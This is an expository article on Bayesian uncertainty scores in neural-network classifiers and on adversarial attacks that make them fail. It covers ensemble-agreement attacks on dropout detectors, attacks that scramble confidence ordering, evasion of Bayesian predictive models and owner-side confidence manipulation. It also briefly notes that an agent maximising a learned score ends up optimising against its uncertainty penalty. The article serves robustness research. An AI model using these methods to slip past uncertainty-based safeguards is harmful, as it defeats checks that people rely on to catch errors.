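# Adversarial and optimized inputs that defeat Bayesian uncertainty estimates

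## What an epistemic uncertainty score measures

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the network's many parameters, called weights, until it gives high probability to the correct classes on a set of labelled examples. The probabilities often serve as a measure of confidence for inputs near the training data, but they can be badly wrong for inputs far from it. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a sketch of a two-class problem, in which a single fitted curve, extended well past the last training point, gives class 1 a probability of 1 where the data hardly constrain the curve.

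The Bayesian remedy is to keep many possible settings of the weights instead of one. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution $p(w)$ over weights before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, which is the probability that the weights $w$ give to the training data $D$. The result is the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

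$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

To classify a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

The plausible networks agree where the training data determine the answer and extrapolate in different ways elsewhere. The spread of their answers measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be removed with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves. For example, a model's best prediction for a fair coin is still fifty-fifty after a million flips. An uncertainty score is any number computed from the collection of networks that should be high wherever a user should not trust the prediction.

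Nobody can compute the integral for a network of useful size, so practical methods replace it with an average over a finite sample of networks. These methods differ in how they obtain the sample.

### Where the sampled networks come from

Monte Carlo dropout is the least demanding way to sample from an approximate posterior, and it needs no change to training. Dropout is an older training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step, so that no unit depends too heavily on particular others. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on. They ran the same input through the network many times, with a different random subset missing each time, and treated the runs as samples from the approximate posterior. They also proved that ordinary dropout training, in effect, minimises the mismatch between the dropout distribution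 and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that puts probabilities on whole functions. But Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that the samples stay in a narrow region around one solution and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

Variational inference turns the problem into an optimization: choose a simple family of distributions, then search within it for the member closest to the posterior. In the version that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight has its own Gaussian distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. Training minimises

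$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right]$$

where $q$ is the simple distribution and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term holds $q$ near the prior and the second rewards fitting the data. Sampling a network afterwards takes one random draw per weight. The price is rigidity. A set of independent Gaussians has a single peak, while the posterior of a large network has many, so the samples miss whatever uncertainty comes from qualitatively different solutions.

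Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose valleys are the weights with high posterior probability. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its slide in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error from the finite steps. If it runs long enough, the positions it visits are samples from the true posterior. Every small step needs a gradient over the whole training set, so the method takes a huge amount of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put the practical limit at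 a few hundred thousand parameters. HMC is therefore used mostly as a reference for judging faster methods.

Other samplers have scaled well past that limit. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), which argues for sampling over rival methods, collects results on image networks of 11 to 73 million parameters, where sampled networks matched or beat strong baselines on held-out data. Sommer and Rügamer think that strictly correcting the error from finite steps isn't worthwhile at this scale, so these samplers give up HMC's exactness to handle larger networks.

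*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative for estimating uncertainty. The method trains several networks (five by default) separately on the full dataset, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order, and averages their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. Ensembles have beaten dropout and variational inference on most benchmarks, and the usual explanation is that networks with different starts reach different solutions. Sommer and Rügamer hold that an ensemble approximates the posterior only in special cases, though Izmailov and colleagues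 found that ensemble predictions were closer to those of HMC than the predictions of standard variational inference were.

### Splitting the entropy

All four methods end with the same object, a list of $T$ probability distributions $p_1, \dots, p_T$ for one input. The next step is to reduce the list to a number. The entropy of a distribution, $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, measures in bits how unpredictable the label is. With two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1 at fifty-fifty. Writing $\bar p$ for the average of the $T$ distributions, the standard decomposition is

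$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Predictive entropy represents total uncertainty, and expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual networks, represents the aleatoric part. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the label and the weights, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain it as the information about the weights that learning the input's true label would provide. If every network makes the same prediction, the label cannot favour one network over another, so the gain is zero.

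Take two networks and two classes, A and B, and let B be the right answer.

| Probability of A, network 1 and network 2 | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both networks output 0.5, the decomposition counts all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. When one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, each is certain but they disagree, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. The two networks that output 0.99 for A are both wrong, but every number in their row is close to zero.

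Mutual information is correctly zero in that last row because it measures disagreement, and the sampled models agree. An error that all the sampled models make together is a shared error, and changing the formula does not expose it. The variance of the two outputs is also zero. Smith and Gal showed that this variance, a common substitute for mutual information, is up to a constant the leading term in mutual information's series expansion, and in practice the two rank inputs in nearly the same order. In a test on genomic data, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) reports rank correlations (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) of 0.85 to 0.98 between mutual information and the standard deviation across samples. Predictive entropy does not help either. Mutual information can never exceed it, so an input that drives the averaged prediction to 0.99 for the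 wrong class leaves at most 0.08 bits of epistemic uncertainty to detect.

The decomposition has other weaknesses that do not involve wrong answers. If the two networks output 0.6 and 0.4, they favour different classes, yet the mutual information is only about 0.03 bits, because each network is so unsure that the average entropy accounts for nearly all of the total. Because of objections like this, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that neither the separate terms nor their sum are suitable for evaluating predictive uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) adds that the mutual information is meaningful only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. If none of the networks can represent the truth, we can learn little about it from their agreement.

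Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition and this measure cannot both be right. In his construction, a hidden bit decides the label of every type 1 input, but the training data are all type 0, with labels that are coin flips independent of the bit. The mutual information for a type 1 input is one bit, and it stays one bit after any amount of such data. A single labelled type 1 example would remove it, so the definition has to specify where the additional data come from.

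In Young's example, the ideal score differs from the one an ensemble computes. Half of an ideal posterior's samples would output 1 for the type 1 input and half would output 0, as in the middle row of the table. Networks that train successfully on many such problems all learn to output 0.5, as in the top row. In a slightly noisy version, where the true mutual information was about 0.53 bits, the value that Young computed from eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits late in training. Calibration checks, which compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, do not detect this underestimate, because 0.5 is the correct frequency given what the data contain. Predictive entropy would still be high, but it would also be low if the networks shared a confident error.

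### Answering only when the score is low

The simplest way to use a score as a safeguard is selective prediction, in which the system answers an input if its score is below a threshold and otherwise declines or hands the case to a person. Gal and Ghahramani suggested this for a post office that sorts letters by zip code and for critical infrastructure in a nuclear power plant. With a higher threshold, the system answers more inputs and makes more errors. Researchers usually evaluate the scheme by varying the threshold across its range and measuring accuracy on the accepted inputs.

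Such an evaluation draws test inputs at random from some source and averages the results. Suppose the model gets one input in a million wrong while giving it a low uncertainty score. A test of 10,000 random inputs then has a 99 percent chance of containing no such input, in which case the safeguard gets a perfect mark. That mark is fair for a user who keeps drawing from the same source, since they will almost never meet such an input either. It means nothing for someone who searches for one, because the network's gradients can guide the search, and the rarity of bad inputs then has little bearing on how hard they are to find.

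Formal guarantees have the same limit. Conformal prediction works on top of any model and outputs sets of labels guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. It requires that test inputs be interchangeable with the ones used for calibration, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that the guarantee fails when the test inputs come from a different distribution. Inputs found by an adversarial search do, so the guarantee does not cover them.

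### Inputs that a search chooses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the alteration, most often by capping how much any one pixel can change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 1 percent allows each pixel to change by up to 2.55. The attacker wants the change within this budget that most increases the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer).

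The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), approximates that change in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that increases the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. The paper attributes the attack's success to networks behaving too much like linear functions. In a linear score over 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1, shifting every pixel randomly up or down by $\epsilon$ moves the score by roughly $100\epsilon$, because the shifts mostly cancel. Shifting every pixel in the direction that matches the sign of its weight moves the score by $10{,}000\epsilon$. A network's robustness to random noise therefore doesn't show that it can withstand an attack of the same size. One network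 in the paper misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

FGSM is designed for speed and does not find the best perturbation. Its iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the total change whenever it exceeds the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the iterated version as the stronger attack. It also gives a targeted form of the gradient step, which moves down the loss for a class the attacker chooses. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction when the target is a Bayesian network or an ensemble, where each sample has its own gradient. Averaging the separate gradients usually gives a weaker attack, which makes a defence look better than it is.

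These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. White-box attackers differ in how they treat a defence. Some ignore it and just raise the loss, and such attacks alone are not a serious test of the defence. Others run an adaptive attack, whose objective includes the defence. Against selective prediction, they search for an input that the model misclassifies with a low uncertainty score. Smith and Gal pointed out that even attackers who ignore the score get some help, because pushing probability towards one wrong class lowers the predictive entropy, which is an upper bound on mutual information.

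The other kind of search does not require an attacker. An agent, a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, may be set to maximise a learned score, which is a trained network's prediction of how good each outcome is. The agent picks whatever scores highest, and the highest-scoring outcomes will include some that the network overrates. The natural precaution is to subtract an uncertainty penalty, proportional to the uncertainty score, from the predicted value. But the agent then optimises against the uncertainty score too, as an adaptive attacker would, even though nobody intended this.

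## How a search finds wrong inputs that score as certain

An adaptive attack on selective prediction has to meet two conditions at once: a wrong label, and an uncertainty score at or below the threshold $\tau$. Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the altered one, $y$ for the right label, $\hat y$ for the class with the highest averaged probability, and $U$ for the uncertainty score. The problem is then

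$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x') \neq y \;\text{ and }\; U(x') \le \tau$$

Gradients do not help with this problem as it stands, because both conditions are all-or-nothing. A small step usually changes neither answer, so it gives no hint of which way to go. Attackers therefore replace the conditions with a smooth loss that falls as the input gets closer to meeting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, started from this objective, in which the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ in advance:

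$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the raw score that the network turns into a probability at the last step. The loss $\ell$ falls as the logit of class $t$ rises above the highest other logit, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the search ends just over the decision boundary, while a larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident error. The constant $c$ balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attacker finds it by trial. It must be roughly the inverse of the size of the loss's gradient. One value of $c$ works for logits, which vary by about a factor of ten, but no single value works for probabilities, which vary by several factors of ten. This difference decided the outcome of the first serious attack on a Bayesian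 detector.

### Making every dropout sample agree

The detector came from Reuben Feinman and colleagues in 2017. It runs the network $L$ times with dropout on, and computes

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \|F_r(x)\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x)\Big\|^2$$

where $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$. This is the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes, and it is zero when all the runs agree. With a threshold of 0.02 it caught 96 percent of adversarial examples from two simple attacks on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and flagged under 1 percent of clean images.

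Carlini and Wagner first tried their own attack without trying to evade the detector, which still caught 75 percent of the resulting inputs on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The detector performed well compared with six of the ten they studied, which did far worse than advertised at this stage.

Next they added the uncertainty score $U$ to the attack's objective. They gave the classifier an eleventh class for flagged inputs, with the logit $(1 + U(x) - \tau)\cdot\max_i Z_i(x)$. This logit is the largest whenever $U$ exceeds $\tau$, so an attack that drives the input towards class $t$ must also bring $U$ below the threshold. The same method had fully defeated other detectors, but this one still caught 60 percent of the attacks. $U$ is computed from probabilities, which barely respond to a change in the input when they are near 0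 or 1 but respond sharply in between. As a result, no choice of $c$ kept the two parts of the objective in balance, and gradient descent rarely made progress. If the evaluation had stopped here, the detector would have looked like a decent defence against attackers who knew about it.

The attack that worked leaves $U$ out altogether. It draws $K$ networks, each with its own fixed pattern of switched-off units, and sums their losses:

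$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If an input makes all $K$ networks output $t$, and $K$ is large enough, then fresh dropout runs will almost certainly output $t$ too. Because the runs agree on the same wrong answer, the variance falls without the attacker having to differentiate it. This attack fooled the detector 98 percent of the time.

Evading the dropout detector required larger changes to the images. The average Euclidean distance between the original and altered image rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people can start to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and the change stayed invisible. An attacker who cannot read the target network's weights does nearly as well. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different subsets of the data, attacked one and tried the resulting images on the other. On MNIST, 90 percent also worked on the second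 network, and 98 percent did when they allowed 15 percent more distortion. Even an attacker with full access doesn't know which units dropout will switch off next, so the search has to find an input that fools networks it has not seen. Carlini and Wagner counted that in the defence's favour and called it the only one of the ten "not completely broken". A determined attacker still beats the detector 98 percent of the time, but no other method increased the required distortion as much on CIFAR-10.

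The detector did so well against an attacker who ignored it because the attack stopped while the variance was still high. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) tracks the variance during a search. The variance first rises, because near the decision boundary some samples give the new class and others still give the old one. It falls again once all the samples give the new class. An attack that stops at the first wrong label therefore stops near the peak, while one that continues reaches low variance even if its objective doesn't include uncertainty. Attack software commonly saves the first misclassified input it finds. Ledda and colleagues point out that if it saves the misclassified input with the lowest score instead, the score falls steadily as the budget grows. The two-stage PGD+ attack of Feng and colleagues first changes the label,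 then lowers the score.

The same effect appears in CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with text. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three different attacks lowered CLIP's predictive entropy along with its accuracy on most of 16 datasets. So the idea that adversarial examples can be detected by their high uncertainty comes partly from attacks that stop early.

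### Certainty as an explicit constraint

A Gaussian process classifier should be easier to defend, because with the usual settings its variance is low near training examples and rises with distance from them. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) tested a rule that rejects any input whose predicted mean or variance falls outside the range that covers 95 percent of clean inputs. They used attacks that were not designed to evade the rule. It worked well on a spam dataset, except against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. It gave mixed results on telling handwritten 1s from 9s, and it worked badly on telling 3s from 8s and on malware.

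A year later Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, aimed one at it. They searched for what they called high-confidence-low-uncertainty examples:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \;\text{ and }\; \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

Confidence here is the probability of the wrong class, and the classifier has only two classes. The altered input must score at least as certain as the original, so any fixed uncertainty threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered one. Smith and Gal had found that the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks is very jagged, which makes this problem hard to solve on them directly. Grosse and colleagues used a Gaussian process as a stand-in because it is smooth enough for a standard optimizer to handle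 the constraints on both confidence and uncertainty.

The search succeeded every time on five two-class tasks, though it often fell just short of the required confidence, at about 0.948. Adding the second constraint to the confidence constraint required little extra perturbation. The average perturbation rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s against 8s and from 0.006 to 0.008 on the spam data, and stayed at 0.053 for 1s against 9s. Dropout, by contrast, forced a fivefold increase on CIFAR-10. The increase was probably smaller here because the Gaussian process gives one fixed answer for each input, while the dropout attacker had to fool many networks at once.

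Grosse and colleagues then fed the same examples to Bayesian neural networks, which had played no part in making them. On clean data, and on examples from an ordinary attack, the Bayesian networks tended to be uncertain when they were wrong. On the new examples, they were often wrong with high confidence and low uncertainty, and they gave low confidence to some inputs they got right, so a user who trusted the score would have kept errors and thrown out correct answers. The tasks were tiny, with a classifier fitted on 750 examples, so the perturbation sizes are weak evidence about modern networks. The transfer still shows that an attacker can craft inputs on a more convenient substitute model.

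### Ruining the score and leaving the label alone

Selective prediction uses only the order of the confidence scores, so an attacker can ruin it without changing any predictions, by making the model less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, do this with one gradient step per image. They compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its own answer, then move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers confidence if the answer is right, or raises it if the answer is wrong. If the step changes the label, they halve $\epsilon$ and try again, up to 15 times. Because the predictions stay the same, monitoring accuracy does not reveal the attack.

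Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes, by averaging the error rate on accepted inputs over all possible thresholds. If a model gets a fraction $e$ of all inputs wrong, this average is highest when the model accepts every error before any right answer, and it then equals $e\,(1 + \ln(1/e))$. The last column below gives that worst value, and the other columns come from Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box experiments, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

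| Model and score | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.0005$ | $\epsilon = 0.005$ | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0, top probability | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| ResNet50, top probability | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet50s, average probability | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet50s, average probability | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
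| MobileNetV2 with dropout, predictive entropy | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, variance | 12.0% | 37.1% | 62.4% | 64.1% |

At the larger budget, the ordering of answers by confidence is close to the worst possible. EfficientNetB0 still got the same 77.67 percent of the images right, but almost all of the most confident fifth of its answers were wrong. The smaller budget is about an eighth of one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, so rounding the image to whole steps would erase the change. The larger budget is a little over one step.

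Training a network to reject some inputs does not help either. SelectiveNet has a separate output that determines which inputs to reject, but in one version trained on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate on accepted images from 0.12 to 7.96 percent.

The most damaging attack on dropout switched it off and worked on the plain network's top probability, which raised the average error for MobileNetV2 to 62.4 percent. Lowering or raising the variance directly gave an error of 45.3 percent. Ledda and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where raising the probability of the class already on top lowered both the variance across samples and the entropy more than minimising the variance did. Carlini and Wagner's objective also failed, so three groups have now found that the uncertainty score is hard to attack by differentiating it but easy to change by other means. This is a concern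 for anyone testing a defence, because a direct attack on the score is the obvious one to try.

It is less clear whether ensembles hold up better. In the table, ten networks resist the small budget about twice as well as one, but lose nearly all of that advantage at the larger budget. Ledda and colleagues concluded that ensembles were the least robust method they tested. With pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, they pushed the variance of a five-network ensemble down to around $10^{-6}$, against $10^{-4}$ for dropout. These results don't really contradict each other, because Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, while Ledda and colleagues compared them with dropout. Raw variances are also hard to compare across methods, because each method would have its own threshold.

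The main practical obstacle to Galil and El-Yaniv's attack is that the attacker must know which answers are right. A second accurate model could supply a good guess. Some attackers would not care which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants to bankrupt a lending company and only needs its model to be very sure of every approval and very unsure of every refusal. The attacker also does not need the target's weights. Using an equal-sized ensemble of different ResNet50s as a proxy, Galil and El-Yaniv raised the average error of the five-network ensemble from 6.4 to 27.9 percent at the larger budget.

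### Steering the whole prediction

These attacks each come with their own objective for their own kind of model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, wrote down a general one. Suppose the user of a Bayesian model relies on the expected value of some quantity $g$, such as the predicted label, a price or a profit. With $w$ for the model's parameters and $D$ for the training data, that expected value is

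$$\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x', w}\,[\,g(x', y)\,]$$

The attacker chooses a target value $G^*$ and looks within the budget for the $x'$ that minimises $J(x') = \|\mu(x') - G^*\|^2$. For a large model nobody can compute $\mu$ exactly, but one can draw samples of $w$ and $y$, and samples are enough. The gradient is

$$\nabla J(x') = 2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^{\top}\, \nabla \mu(x')$$

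$$\nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x', w}\big[\nabla g(x',y) + g(x',y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

The gradient of $J$ is the product of two expectations: how far the prediction is from the target, and how fast the prediction changes with the input. The attacker estimates each by averaging over its own batch of samples, because the product of the estimates is unbiased only if they are uncorrelated, and reusing one batch would correlate them. At each step, the attacker draws two new batches, multiplies the estimates, uses the product to move the input, and pulls the input back inside the budget if it has left.

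Arce and colleagues illustrate this with a winery that reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency. The agency predicts quality with a small Bayesian network, and the bottle's value rises steeply with quality. The true measurements gave an expected value of about 1.4, and changing them by a size of 0.5 raised it to the target of 3.

Their other attack picks a whole target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between it and the model's averaged prediction. The gradient is then

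$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\,[\nabla p(y \mid x', w)]}{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\,[p(y \mid x', w)]}\right]$$

A ratio of two sample averages is a biased estimate of the ratio of the true averages. Arce and colleagues remove this bias by choosing sample sizes at random and adding corrections, computed from larger and larger samples, that cancel the error on average. In the wine example, they aimed for a prediction with twice the mean and four times the variance. With a change of size 0.7, the predicted probability that the wine scored above 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9.

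An attacker often needs only partial knowledge. One who did not know the agency's network architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything, and one with a third of the training data ended 0.73 short of the target value of 3. But an attacker who knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements ended 1.36 short, hardly better than no attack. In a simple linear model with synthetic data, an attacker who had different data and a different prior could not increase the predictive variance at any budget. These are small models, and the method takes more computation as the number of posterior samples it needs grows.

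### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

If the target distribution puts all its probability on one class $c$, the divergence reduces to $-\log \bar p_c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the averaged probability of that class. This is the ordinary classification loss, applied to the averaged prediction. An attacker might equally well compute a loss for each of the $T$ sampled networks and average those. The gradients show the difference:

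$$\nabla(-\log \bar p_c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{t,c}}{\sum_s p_{s,c}}\;\nabla(-\log p_{t,c})$$

The average of the losses gives every network the same weight, $1/T$. The loss of the average weights each network by the probability it gives to class $c$. When $c$ is the right class and the attacker is raising the loss, nearly all the weight goes to the networks that still answer correctly.

| Probability of the right class in each network | Averaged probability | Loss of the average | Average of the losses |
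|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.000000001 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An attacker who maximises the average of the networks' losses will choose the top row, where one network is badly wrong but the averaged prediction is still right. Maximising the loss of the averaged prediction instead leads to the bottom row and the wrong label. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the averaged prediction, and it can grow a lot while the latter hardly changes. Feng and colleagues therefore advise attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, at least when the loss is convex.

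Summing the networks' losses worked for Carlini and Wagner because they minimized the sum towards a chosen class $t$, and each network's term stops falling once that network favours $t$ by a margin of $\kappa$. One badly fooled network cannot make up for the others, so the sum reaches its minimum only when every network answers $t$, and then the average answers $t$ as well. Requiring every network to answer $t$, rather than only requiring a wrong label, lowers the variance.

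A cruder error is to use a single sampled network at each step of the attack. Zimmermann (2019, *Comment on Adv-BNN*) examined a Bayesian network trained on adversarial examples, whose developers had reported that it resisted attack better than an ordinary network trained on such examples. They had drawn one set of weights per step, and a gradient from one draw can point in an unrepresentative direction. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, their attack with a budget of 0.07 left the Bayesian network with 21.1 percent accuracy and the ordinary network with 10.8 percent. When Zimmermann averaged the gradients over many draws, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell to 8.6 percent. Averaging gradients amounts to attacking the average of the losses, so even the weaker of the two attacks removed the advantage.

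### Making good inputs look doubtful

Reversing the sign of the objective gives an attack that raises uncertainty, which Ledda and colleagues call an underconfidence attack. They describe it as a threat to availability because the system's answers stay correct but people stop using them. In their example, a doctor who reads tumour scans has to recheck by hand every case that the software marks as uncertain. They defined this attack but did not test it.

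Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST digits by variational inference, and used predictive entropy to separate digits from notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. Without an attack, the digits had low entropy and the letters had high entropy, as they should. To raise the entropy of a digit, the attacker sets the target $G^*$ to equal probability for all ten classes. A change of size 0.5 made entropy nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but a change of the same size also came close to erasing the difference. When Arce and colleagues applied the attack to a half-and-half mixture of digits and letters and kept only the inputs with the lowest entropy, accuracy fell sharply at every threshold.

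Their experiments with linear regression suggest when raising uncertainty is easy. In that model the variance of a prediction is $x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma^2$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ grows as data come in and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, which does not depend on the input. With 1,000 training points the first term is tiny, and attacks on the variance are generally ineffective. With 10 points they work, mostly by moving the input away from the training data. They also work with 1,000 points if the two input features are nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then hardly cover inputs on which the features differ. Real images have a vast number of directions that the training data hardly cover.

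Some researchers now test defences against attacks that raise uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes one that maximises predictive entropy alongside the usual attacks on accuracy. The attacker may also be the model's owner. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), a dishonest institution wants to turn certain people away and blame the model's uncertainty. Its attack, Mirage, changes the model rather than the inputs. It lowers the model's confidence in a chosen region and keeps its accuracy elsewhere, so that everyone in the region is refused and the refusals appear to come from genuine uncertainty. The paper proposes checking whether the model's confidence in each region matches how often it is right there.

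## Tests of Bayesian networks under attack

Carlini and Wagner defeated one dropout detector on two datasets of small images, which left open whether other Bayesian methods would resist attack better. Three papers from 2017 and 2018 suggested that they might, because Bayesian uncertainty rose on adversarial examples. All three used attacks designed to change the predicted label, without accounting for the uncertainty score. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who does not know about the safeguard or does not try to evade it.

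### Early reports that the score rises

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, trained dropout networks on MNIST digits with a new objective. Ordinary dropout training penalises the approximate posterior for including weights that the true posterior rules out, but not for leaving out weights that the true posterior allows, so the network is overconfident. The new objective corrects this by an adjustable amount.

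Li and Gal's first attack took one gradient step that lowered the probability of the network's top class. As the step grew, the predictive entropy of the dropout networks kept rising, while an ordinary network with the same architecture became very confident of a wrong label even when the image still looked like a 7. The second attack took up to 40 steps towards class 0, each of size 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain after 40 steps, and when they became confident, the image looked like a zero. This would be ideal for a safeguard, since classifying such an image as a zero is not an error. Li and Gal called the results initial and said that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

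Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four ways of approximating the posterior, also on MNIST. These were dropout, variational inference with independent Gaussians, a method that lets the weights within a layer vary together, and probabilistic backpropagation, which passes means and variances through the network. The attack was FGSM, using the gradient of the prediction averaged over 100 samples. They recorded predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of samples that do not predict the most common class. All three rose as the attack got stronger, much as they did under random noise, and they concluded that the networks treat adversarial images as lying away from the training data.

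FGSM makes this result easier to get because its single step may well end near the decision boundary, where the scores peak. The same paper also reports the worrying result that the network trained by probabilistic backpropagation was highly confident on two kinds of random noise, which matched MNIST's pixel statistics but contained no digits.

Smith and Gal moved to photographs of cats and dogs, because defences that work on MNIST often fail elsewhere. They took a large network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer, and used dropout only there, with 20 runs per image. The detector had to tell adversarial images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random image from the mixture. Guessing gives 0.5. These are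 the results for a budget of 5 brightness steps out of 255:

| Attack | Labels changed | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Iterated | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterated, with momentum | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

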